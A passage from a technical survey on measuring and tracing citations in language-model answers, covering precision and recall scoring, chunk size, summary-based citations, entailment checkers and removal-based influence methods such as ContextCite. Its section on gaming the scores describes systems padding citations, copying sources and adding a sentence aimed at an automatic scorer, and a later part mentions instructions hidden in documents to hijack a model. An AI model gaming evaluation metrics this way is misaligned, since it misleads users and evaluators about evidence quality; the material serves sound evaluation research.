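Precision depends on how the evaluator treats P3, which only partly supports c3. Under the strict rules of both 2023 papers, [3] gets no credit because c3 lacks full support, so precision is 1/3. Under a more lenient rule, like the one in *DeepScholar-Bench*, a citation counts even if it supports only part of the sentence, so precision is 2/3. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) gives half credit for partial support, which would make precision 1/2 and raise recall to 3/8.

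After the correction, coverage is still 3/4, but recall rises to 3/4 and precision to 4/4. Both citations for c3 now count, because c3 would lose its support if either were removed. No citation can fix c4, which has no support set. The model would have to delete the claim or find another source.

These scores treat each clause as a separate claim, whereas both 2023 papers scored whole sentences. The Harlow Bridge answer is one sentence, and c4 leaves it without full support, so sentence-level scoring would give it zero recall and zero strict precision both before and after the correction. Martin and colleagues object that sentence-level scoring penalises sentences with several claims too heavily and rewards unnatural text made of short, single-claim sentences.

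### Ways to game the scores

A system can raise its scores without giving readers better evidence. The table uses ALCE's precision rule to compare the original and corrected answers with three attempts to do this.

| Version of the answer | Coverage | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.29 |
| Corrected | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0.86 |
| Every claim cites all four passages | 4/4 | 3/4 | 5/16 | 0.44 |
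| Only c1 has a citation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/1 | 0.40 |
| The answer contains only c1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |

Citing everything triples recall, because the citations for c2 and c3 now include the passages needed to support them. Only 5 of the 16 citations are useful, but the original precision was so low that F1 still rises. With hundreds of retrieved passages, precision would fall much further.

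Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe their program for a competition to generate fact-checking articles. One of the competition's four scores, evidence coverage, measured how much of the supplied evidence an article covered. The program withheld empty or irrelevant pages from the model, then added a sentence to the finished article listing them as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". Truong and Tian say they designed this step for the automatic scorer.

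The team's evidence coverage was 0.902, against 0.329 for the organisers' baseline, and the team came third of nine. Its articles matched the professional fact-checkers' articles no better than the baseline's did (0.295 against 0.298). The added sentence probably explains only part of the gain in coverage, because the program also gave the model at least one sentence from every usable source.

Citing only the easy claims raises precision but lowers coverage. If the original answer dropped its citations for c2 and c3, precision would rise from 1/3 to 1/1, recall would not change, and coverage would fall from 3/4 to 1/4. A support rate calculated only over cited claims would not show this drop in coverage, which is why Zhang and colleagues report it alongside a rate calculated over all claims.

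A system can score well on all three measures by writing very little. If a user asks for the history of the Harlow Bridge, the answer "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931 [1]" gets perfect scores. Catching this requires comparing the answer with what a good answer should contain. Song and colleagues therefore add a completeness score, the share of necessary facts that the answer includes. They also score relevance, because a system could otherwise pad its answer with easy, well-cited facts that the user didn't ask for.

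Copying a source also earns high citation scores. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, while ChatGPT's recall was 73.6%. Returning only the first two sentences gave 98.7% for both. On ALCE's other measures, the full copy stood out mainly for its low fluency score, which was 20.8 compared with ChatGPT's 66.6. It still contained 35.1% of the expected answers, compared with ChatGPT's 40.4%, while the two-sentence copy contained only 18.9%. Evaluators who drop the fluency test because modern models write well, as Martin and colleagues do, therefore lose much of the protection against copying whole passages.

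Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in public search engines. Annotators tended to rate answers as less useful when they came from engines with higher citation precision (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four engines). For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

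Gaming matters more when developers train a model on the scores, because training favours any behaviour that raises them. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose training reward includes citation recall and precision. For uncited claims, a language model judges whether a citation was necessary, which discourages the agent from leaving difficult claims uncited. For precision, the judge assesses all the passages cited for a claim as one combined text, so adding an irrelevant passage to a good one might not lower the agent's score.

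### Chunk size

The length of the passages a model can cite also affects the scores. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 585 questions about long documents. Each model received the full document in numbered chunks and cited the chunk numbers as it wrote. The researchers varied the chunk size from 1 to 32 sentences without changing the text.

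Larger chunks put more text behind each citation. Two citations cover 16 sentences if each chunk has eight sentences, and two sentences if each chunk has one. To separate the effect of chunk size from that of the amount of text cited, Wang and colleagues grouped the models' statements by the total number of sentences cited and compared chunk sizes within each group.

Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained information relevant to the statement. For recall, a language model read all the cited chunks together and gave a score of 1 if they fully supported the statement, 0.5 if they partly supported it and 0 if they didn't support it.

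Scoring the union stops recall from changing when the same text is divided into different chunks. If P2 and P3 were neighbouring sentences in one document, they could form two chunks or one. Neither of the two chunks would fully support c3 if checked separately, but the combined chunk would. The union fully supports c3 in both cases.

In all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, citation F1 was highest at a chunk size larger than the smallest available. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 sentences in the other four. The table shows F1 for three of the models on statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences.

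| Model | 2-sentence chunks | 4-sentence chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.536 | 0.547 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.398 | 0.677 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 0.393 | 0.694 |

The smallest model appears to cite best with two-sentence chunks, but both larger models overtake it with four-sentence chunks, and the largest reaches 0.773 with eight-sentence chunks. If a benchmark uses only one chunk size, that choice can therefore determine which model ranks first.

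The best chunk size also depends on the task. In the same group of statements, the 70-billion-parameter model did best with four-sentence chunks on questions that combine facts from separate Wikipedia articles. It did best with 16-sentence chunks on summaries of government reports, where the evidence runs in long continuous stretches.

Some of the improvement comes from the definition of precision. A chunk counts as correct if any part of it is relevant, so longer chunks are more likely to count. For the largest model, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, and that recall fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations. The drop in recall explains why F1 stops rising, but the lenient definition of precision could still account for much of the earlier rise.

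The grouping may also exaggerate the difference. A model can cite eight sentences with a single eight-sentence chunk, but needs eight separate citations when each chunk is one sentence. Among statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.667 on 1,077 statements with eight-sentence chunks and 0.372 on 339 statements with single-sentence chunks. A model may cite that many separate sentences because the evidence is hard to find, so the single-sentence group may contain harder cases.

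Wang and colleagues did not measure how long readers take to check each kind of citation. A large chunk may score higher but give the reader more text to search.

### Citations to a summary

Some systems shorten retrieved documents before the model reads them, which saves computation. If another model writes the summaries, a citation may point to text that has no recorded link to an original source. Mody measured how much this affects citation scores.

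Mody retrieved documents, compressed them in several ways, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer from the compressed text with citations. Mody then scored each citation twice, checking claims against the compressed text the model saw (the emitted score) and against the original sentences behind that text (the grounded score).

Compression methods that copy sentences can keep a link from each copy to its original. RECOMP writes summaries and keeps no links. LLMLingua-2 deletes less important words, and Mody's setup for it kept no links either. For these two methods, a program ranked the original sentences by how many words they shared with each piece of compressed text. A support checker then examined the top ten and kept each sentence that supported the whole piece on its own. If it found none, the citation scored zero.

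The table shows precision on 944 factual questions, with each method set to keep at most a quarter of the text. RECOMP's summaries were much shorter, about 8% of the original length.

| Compression method | Emitted precision | Grounded precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Copying selected sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| RECOMP | 0.86 | 0.12 |

RECOMP scores best when citations are checked against its summaries, but its citations are among the hardest to trace to their sources. On questions about research papers, its citation precision was 0.55 against the summaries and 0.06 against the sources. On the factual questions, 17% of claims lacked support when checked against the summaries, and 88% did when checked against the recovered sources.

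Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with a summary as support from the original. In one example, the model answers that Virginia has 34 state parks and cites document 1, which gives that number. But document 1 is RECOMP's summary and has no link to a source, so a reader can't use the citation to check whether the number is right. In the Harlow Bridge case, a summary that wrongly included "repairs were finished in 2023" would make c4 look supported.

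The size of the gap is uncertain. Mody warns that the same checker both recovered the original sentences and scored the claims against them, so its mistakes could reinforce each other. It may wrongly accept a sentence as the source of a summary and repeat the error when it scores the claim, or it may wrongly reject the true source, in which case the citation gets no credit. The overall direction of the error is unknown, and nobody compared the verdicts with human judgements. A different checker, run on 100 of the factual questions, gave RECOMP similar scores of 0.78 and 0.13.

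Even with the second checker, a single original sentence has to support a whole piece of summary. If a summary correctly combined P2 and P3 into one sentence that states c3, the program would find no source, because c3 needs both passages, and would count c3 as unsupported. The 88% figure therefore probably includes some claims that the originals do support.

Copying sentences keeps the links intact, but it can leave out facts the answer needs. On the factual questions, the model gave 34% of the expected answers with the full documents and 26% with the copied sentences.

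## Matching claims to passages by meaning

One way to trace a claim is to search the passages for text that supports it after the answer is written. This requires only the answer and the passages, so it works whichever model wrote the answer. Most systems first run a fast search for passages that resemble the claim, then use a slower support checker to determine whether those passages support it.

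### Finding candidates

Some searches compare words and others compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrievers use to represent texts. The model that produces them learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of how close two lists are is cosine similarity:

- **sim(a, b)** = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The score is 1 when the lists are proportional and near 0 when they have little in common. The program keeps every passage whose score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold gives the checker less irrelevant text to read but can miss more sources.

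The formula can also compare texts by the words they contain. Each text gets a list with one entry per vocabulary word, 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Then a · b is the number of words the texts share. The reworded c2, which names the Harlow Bridge, has 12 different words. P4 has 13, and they share 11, so their similarity is 11 ÷ √(12 × 13) = 0.88. The table gives the scores for all four reworded claims.

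| Claim | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: opened in 1931 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| c2: closed in 2019 after cracks were found | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| c3: £4 million approved two years later | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| c4: repairs finished in 2023 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

P4 gets the highest score for c2, although it describes another bridge. P2 contains every word of c2 but scores slightly lower because it also gives the opening year. No threshold would keep P2 and reject P4. No single threshold suits all the claims either. At 0.5, the search finds both sources for c1 but misses P2 for c3, and it returns P1 for c4, which has no source.

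Embeddings would help with c1, because "open since 1931" and "opened in 1931" mean nearly the same thing. They would probably still rate P4 highly for c2, since the two sentences differ in little more than one letter of a name. Another common method, BM25, counts shared words but gives more weight to rare ones and adjusts for passage length. On these four passages, a standard version of BM25 still puts P4 slightly ahead, because "Harlow" appears in three of them and so gets little weight. The name would get much more weight in a large collection where few documents mention it.

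In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) measured how well such searches find evidence. They gave BM25 and Dragon, an embedding method, about 20 documents along with the question and the correct answer. When a single document stated the answer outright, BM25 found it 98.5% of the time and Dragon 99.4%. When the answer depended on two to four documents, BM25 found only 48.7% of the documents needed and Dragon 70.4%. The first document in a chain of reasoning often shares no words with the final answer, just as P2 shares few words with c3.

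Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a passage agrees with a claim. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, tried a word-based score for separating claims the sources contradicted from claims they didn't mention. It ranked a pair of examples in the right order less than 1% of the time, far worse than guessing. A likely reason is that a contradicting passage repeats most of the claim's words, while a passage on another subject does not.

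### Checking support

The support checker decides whether a candidate supports, or entails, the claim. Researchers call this task natural language inference. Some checkers are small models trained for the task, and others are general language models given written instructions. Many return a probability of support, which the system compares with a second threshold, often 0.5.

For c2, a good checker accepts P2 and rejects P4. For c3, it correctly rejects P2 and P3 when given each one separately, because neither is enough to support the claim alone. A program that checks one passage at a time therefore wrongly reports that c3 has no source.

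To avoid this, the program has to test small combinations of passages. One option is the bottom-up search by Li, Chen and colleagues, which combines only passages that give partial support.

The program can also start with all the candidates and remove them one at a time. If the remaining passages still support the claim, the removed passage stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. For c3, the checker first confirms that the four passages together support the claim. The program can then discard P1 and P4 but must keep P2 and P3, so it finds {P2, P3} in five checks. This method finds only one minimal set per run. For c1, it would discard P1, keep P2 and never report that P1 is enough on its own.

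Neither search can recover a passage that the first step discarded. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, P2 never reaches the checker for c3. When the context is short, it is safer to skip the first step and give the checker every passage.

### eTracer

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares all answer and source sentences in one pass and looks for contradictions as well as support. The system takes an answer and its source documents, both split into sentences, and produces a grid with a row for each answer sentence and a column for each source sentence. An entry is +1 if the source sentence supports the answer sentence, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it is irrelevant.

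Suppose each claim in the Harlow Bridge answer were its own sentence, and a fifth passage, P5, dated the bridge's closure to 2018. The ideal grid would be:

| Claim | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| c3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| c4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P5 contradicts c2 directly. It contradicts c3 only when combined with P3, because 2018 to 2021 is three years. Like TROVE, the grid doesn't show how supporting passages combine, so c1 and c3 each have two +1 entries although only c3 needs both passages.

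To fill in the grid, eTracer joins the answer and the sources into one text and puts a marker after every sentence. A network with 395 million parameters reads the whole text and produces a list of numbers for each marker. Each list reflects both the marker's own sentence and the other sentences in the text. A small classifier then uses the lists for one answer sentence and one source sentence to label the pair. A system that reads each pair separately has to run its network about 73 times per answer.

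Chu and colleagues trained and tested eTracer on 700 human-written answers in seven fields, including medicine and finance. Their annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs of sentences but only 94 contradicting pairs, so other annotators wrote passages that added 3,246 contradictions. Some of these were explicit, such as a negation or a changed fact, and others had to be inferred.

The table shows F1 scores on the test answers. The second system uses the same network and training data as eTracer but processes one pair at a time. The two general language models received seven worked examples.

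| System | Support | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTracer | 75.6 | 89.2 | 82.4 |
| Same network, one pair at a time | 72.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.1 | 85.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 74.5 | 76.3 |

Reading everything together helps far more with contradictions than with support. On support, eTracer scores slightly below two now-dated general models and misses 31% of the supporting sentences. Its main advantages for finding sources are its small size and speed.

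Some of eTracer's gain on contradictions may come from how Chu and colleagues built the test. They put each invented contradiction in its own paragraph, and eTracer may have learned to recognise those paragraphs. When they shuffled the source sentences, its contradiction score fell to 70.4, about the same as the pair-by-pair system's. But eTracer must also have learned something more general, because it found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions in the test, while the pair-by-pair system found one.

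Chu and colleagues also asked 30 people to decide whether to reuse sentences from answers. Some of the sentences had contradicting evidence in their sources. To test the display separately from the system, they highlighted evidence that human annotators had chosen. Participants correctly rejected 27.9% of the contradicted sentences with no highlights, 23.4% with only supporting evidence highlighted, and 51.9% with both kinds highlighted. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. A tool that shows only supporting evidence may therefore do little to help readers notice a conflict.

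### How accurate support checkers are

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven sets of claims that people had already checked against evidence. Models were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 scored about 80% after training on this data. GPT-4, without that training, scored 73% and 79% on the two halves of the test.

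More recent work often uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its measure is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of two rates:

- **Balanced accuracy** = ½ × (supported claims accepted ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims rejected ÷ all unsupported claims)

Random guessing scores 50%. In 2025, *HalluGuard* listed MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for the task, at 77.4%. By November 2026, the highest score on the public leaderboard was 79.45%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system their company sells, which combines the verdicts of three models. That score is too close to the leaderboard's highest to show which system is better.

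The best system in *AttributionBench* had a macro-F1 of only 62% on ExpertQA, a dataset of specialist questions. Two years later, in 2026, the top systems all scored between 59% and 61% on the same source. Language models improved greatly at other tasks in that time, so the slow progress here suggests that the labels are part of the problem. Li, Yue and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and traced 27% of them to the annotators having seen the whole web page when the model saw only an excerpt.

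People also disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. In *FACTUM* (2026), a model's agreement with human judges was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judges' agreement with each other was 0.71. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three recent models with two annotators who labelled separate samples. The models agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%.

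A single accuracy score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepts 89.1% but catches only 66.6%. At GauntletScore's rates, a checker given 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones would flag about 163 of the supported claims and 77 of the unsupported ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

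Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found the same tendency to reject good sources. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 citations from one long report in which they had planted errors. The models caught at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors but rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that supported their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in accuracy at judging support were within the margin of error.

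### Typical mistakes

Checkers can be too strict about numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often rejected claims containing any rounded figure until the researchers changed its instructions. A fixed rule for comparing numbers can make this worse. GauntletScore's rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Training on similar examples helps. In *FISCAL* (2025), it raised MiniCheck-7B's accuracy on financial claims from 72% to 87%, though only from 69% to 76% on a separate financial test.

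Readers disagree about scope because they differ on how much exaggeration to allow. In the audit of multimodal search, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported. The researchers attributed this to the model applying their rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator. Among the errors that Leung and colleagues planted, some of the hardest to catch were understated figures and claims that mixed true and false details.

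Checkers now handle plain negation well, and the models in that study caught nearly all of it. Contradictions that require inference are harder to detect. In tests by Chu and colleagues, GPT-4o's F1 score was 89.5 on explicit contradictions and 61.5 on implied ones, while eTracer scored 95.2 and 85.4.

A checker can infer too much from a passage or too little. In one example from *AttributionBench*, the evidence describes a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he became a traitor. In other cases it rejected good evidence because it failed to draw a simple conclusion. A checker that infers too little would reject {P2, P3} for c3 because neither passage contains the words "two years".

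A model can miss a wrong detail in a long claim. One LLM-AggreFact dataset pairs news articles with summaries several sentences long, and 57 of the summaries aren't supported by their articles. One of GauntletScore's models caught 21 of these when it read each summary as a whole. The full system, which also checks the parts of each summary separately, caught 33.

### What entailment leaves out

Even a perfect checker would judge only whether the cited passages support the claim. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is a poor measure of citation quality. In their example, an answer explains the concept of inertia and cites a science-fiction film script, although the retriever also found better sources. The script supports the sentence, so the citation gets full marks. In the Harlow Bridge case, an entailment score rates P1 and P2 equally as sources for c1, even if P1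 comes from an anonymous blog and P2 from the bridge's engineers.

Xu and colleagues also object to giving a partly supporting citation no credit when the retriever found nothing better. Some statements don't need a retrieved source, because they repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences.

Their method therefore gives the evaluator the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages. The evaluator first decides whether each statement should be based on a retrieved passage. It then lists changes that would improve the citations, such as adding missing evidence or removing a misleading source, and rates the citations using this list. Human annotators followed a similar procedure for 1,200 answers and rated each statement's citations from 1 to 5.

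On the 1,000 answers in the test set, the new method's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.22 for the recall score from an older entailment method. The gap overstates the weakness of entailment, because the older method used a much weaker model. With GPT-4o as the checker, the correlation for entailment recall was 0.53. The annotators also worked from guidelines that Xu and colleagues had written around their own principles, which favours the new method.

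In the first step of *CiteEval*, annotators label a fact "parametric" when it is missing from the question, the passages and the rest of the answer. They would label c4 as parametric and c1 as retrieved. They would label c1 that way even if the model had known the opening year from training and ignored the passages, so the labels don't establish where the model got a claim.

### Support without influence

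Every method in this section has the same limit. The search and the checker compare two texts without using any information about how the model produced the answer. If the model had written c1 from memory, P1 would still have a similarity of 1.00 and pass the support check.

Matching an answer to training data has this problem too. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents for exact copies of phrases in an answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary.

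The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the ones with the least common combinations of words, about one for every 20 words or word parts in the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the answer as the search terms.

In one example, OLMo generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool shows training documents containing the same words. Readers can open the original web pages and judge whether to trust them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. If more than ten documents contain a phrase, the tool picks ten at random, and the model might have generated the same sentence without any of them. A match may also fail to support the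 claim. For example, if a model generated c2 from memory, the tool could match the phrase "closed in 2019 after cracks were found in its deck" to a page about the Marlow Bridge.

Exact matching can also miss a true source that uses different wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match with the original, leaving short fragments that appeared in many other documents. For snippets longer than about 15 words or symbols, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source near the top.

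## Removing passages to measure their influence

A knockout test measures the influence of passages by running the model again with some of them removed. The most common version deletes a passage from the context and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the original answer word for word, instead of having it write a new one.

### Leave-one-out scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a claim is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the context, the question and the answer so far. The leave-one-out score of passage *i* is the drop in the logarithm of that probability when the program removes the passage:

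- **LOO(i)** = ln p(claim | all passages) − ln p(claim | all passages except i)

A score of 0 means removing the passage made no difference, and 0.69 means it halved the claim's probability. A negative score means the claim became more likely without the passage.

Suppose the model gives c1, "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931", these invented probabilities. P3 and P4 stay in the context throughout.

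| Passages removed | Probability of c1 | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| P2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.20 | 1.50 |

Removing either P1 or P2 alone seems to make no difference, but removing both lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20. {P1} and {P2} are each a support set for c1, so either passage can support the claim without the other. Single knockouts can therefore miss the sources of any claim that has more than one support set.

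Knockout tests work better for c2, which has only one support set. They might also explain its wrong citation. If removing P4 made c2 less likely, P4 influenced the claim, even though it describes a different bridge.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with spare sources by measuring each passage's effect both with and without the others. Imagine starting with neither P1 nor P2 and adding them one at a time, in each possible order:

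- **P1 first:** P1 raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88, an increase of 1.48 in log-probability. P2 then adds 0.02.
- **P2 first:** P2 raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, an increase of 1.50. P1 then adds 0.00.

A passage's Shapley value is the average increase it produces over all the orders. For P1 this is (1.48 + 0.00) ÷ 2 = 0.74, and for P2 it is (0.02 + 1.50) ÷ 2 = 0.76. The two values add up to 1.50, the full joint drop, so the method divides all of the credit between the passages.

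For *n* passages the formula is:

- **φ(i)** = the sum, over every group S of the other passages, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the claim's log-probability when the context contains only the passages in S, and |S| is the number of passages in S. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the passages in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

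An exact calculation needs a model run for every possible group of passages, which is impractical for long contexts. The usual shortcut, which *TracLLM* (2025) describes, is to add the passages one by one in several random orders and average the change each passage makes.

In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on the error of this shortcut. They sample 50 orders of about ten sentences, which takes roughly 500 evaluations. For ten sentences at 95% confidence, their formula guarantees only that each estimate is within about half of the largest possible value. Reducing that to a tenth would take about 1,200 orders. Typical errors are smaller than these limits.

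Chen and colleagues reduce the compute each evaluation needs by replacing the language model with a three-million-parameter network. They trained it to rank sentences that people had marked as useful above the rest, so its scores predict which sentences would help answer a question. The scores don't measure what influenced a particular model's answer.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates every passage's influence from a few dozen runs. It usually treats each sentence of the context as a passage, and works as follows:

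1. **Remove sentences at random.** The program makes 32 shortened versions of the context. In each one, every sentence has a 50% chance of staying. Researchers call these removals ablations.
2. **Score the original statement.** For each version, the model calculates the probability of the statement it originally wrote.
3. **Rescale the probabilities.** The program converts each probability *p* to its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but logits have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
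4. **Fit a linear formula.** The program looks for weights that make b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … as close as possible to the logits. Each v is 1 if that sentence was present and 0 if it was not.
5. **Read off the scores.** The weight w of a sentence is its influence score.

The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also means that few runs can be enough, because the number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

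In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the answer's probability, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear formula fitted this case well after 32 runs.

ContextCite's runs take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although a computer can do them all at once. The same runs can be used to trace every other statement in the answer.

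### How well its scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two tests. The top-k log-probability drop measures how much less likely the statement becomes when the program removes the *k* highest-scoring sentences:

- **Top-k drop** = ln p(statement | full context) − ln p(statement | context without the top k sentences)

A larger drop means the method found sentences with more influence. For c1, P2 has the higher Shapley value, so the top-1 test removes P2, and the drop is 0.02. The top-2 drop is 1.50. A low top-1 drop can therefore occur even when the method chose well, because the best source has a duplicate.

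The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses fresh random ablations. For each one, the program adds up the scores of the remaining sentences to predict the statement's probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so it is 1 if the predictions put all the ablations in the right order.

The tests covered two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a single Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise). With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four simpler methods on both tests. The simpler methods were leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) and embedding similarity.

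When only one sentence is removed (k = 1), ContextCite can at best tie with leave-one-out, which by definition finds the sentence whose removal does the most damage. But leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence, and the TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences. Embedding similarity did worse, which is direct evidence that resemblance is a weak substitute for influence. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but much worse on Phi-3-mini.

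In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) ran ContextCite on the same three datasets with other models as well. The table shows ContextCite's LDS.

| Model | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

All three models score lowest on HotpotQA, possibly because its questions need facts from several documents, and the effects of those facts may not be additive.

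Both tests define influence as the effect of removal, which is also how ContextCite calculates its scores. A more independent check is to plant a known cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make the model ignore the user's request. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text got the highest score. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of cases for one attack and 85% for another, with about 20 cases of each. These are easy cases, though, because a planted instruction has no duplicate and isn't something the model learned in training.

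In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The researchers had planted a different string of text to cause the refusal. But the model also refused when they took that string out, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

### Where a linear fit fails

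A linear formula assumes that each passage has the same effect whatever else is in the context. Redundant passages break this assumption. For c1, fitting the formula to the logits of all four combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives a weight of 1.69 to P1 and 1.89 to P2. Converting its predictions back to probabilities gives:

| Passages removed | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
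|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| P2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| P1 and P2 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The weights are more useful than the leave-one-out scores because they show that both passages matter. However, the predictions consistently exaggerate the effect of removing one passage and understate the effect of removing both.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few ablations and calculating the LDS on them to decide whether to trust the scores. That may not catch this problem. The LDS for these four combinations is 0.95 because the predictions are in almost the right order, even though their sizes are wrong. Comparing the predicted and actual probabilities directly would be a better check.

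Additional copies of a fact make its influence harder to detect. If five sentences state the same fact, a random ablation has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five. With 32 ablations, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five. In that case the probability of the generated claim might never fall, and all five sentences would score close to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a lower LDS when they scored individual words instead of sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

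### Cheaper estimates

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up leave-one-out with four techniques:

- **Reusing earlier work.** A model processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't affect its calculations for the text before it. Storing those calculations saves about half the work without changing the scores.
- **Removing paragraphs first.** The program scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and scores only their sentences. If a document has ten paragraphs of five sentences, it might do ten runs to choose two paragraphs and then ten much shorter runs, instead of 50 long ones.
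- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates the probability of the large model's answer.
- **Filtering with a smaller model.** The small model discards the sentences that seem least important, and the large model scores the rest. In a test on HotpotQA, small models could discard half of the sources and still keep 90% of the important ones.

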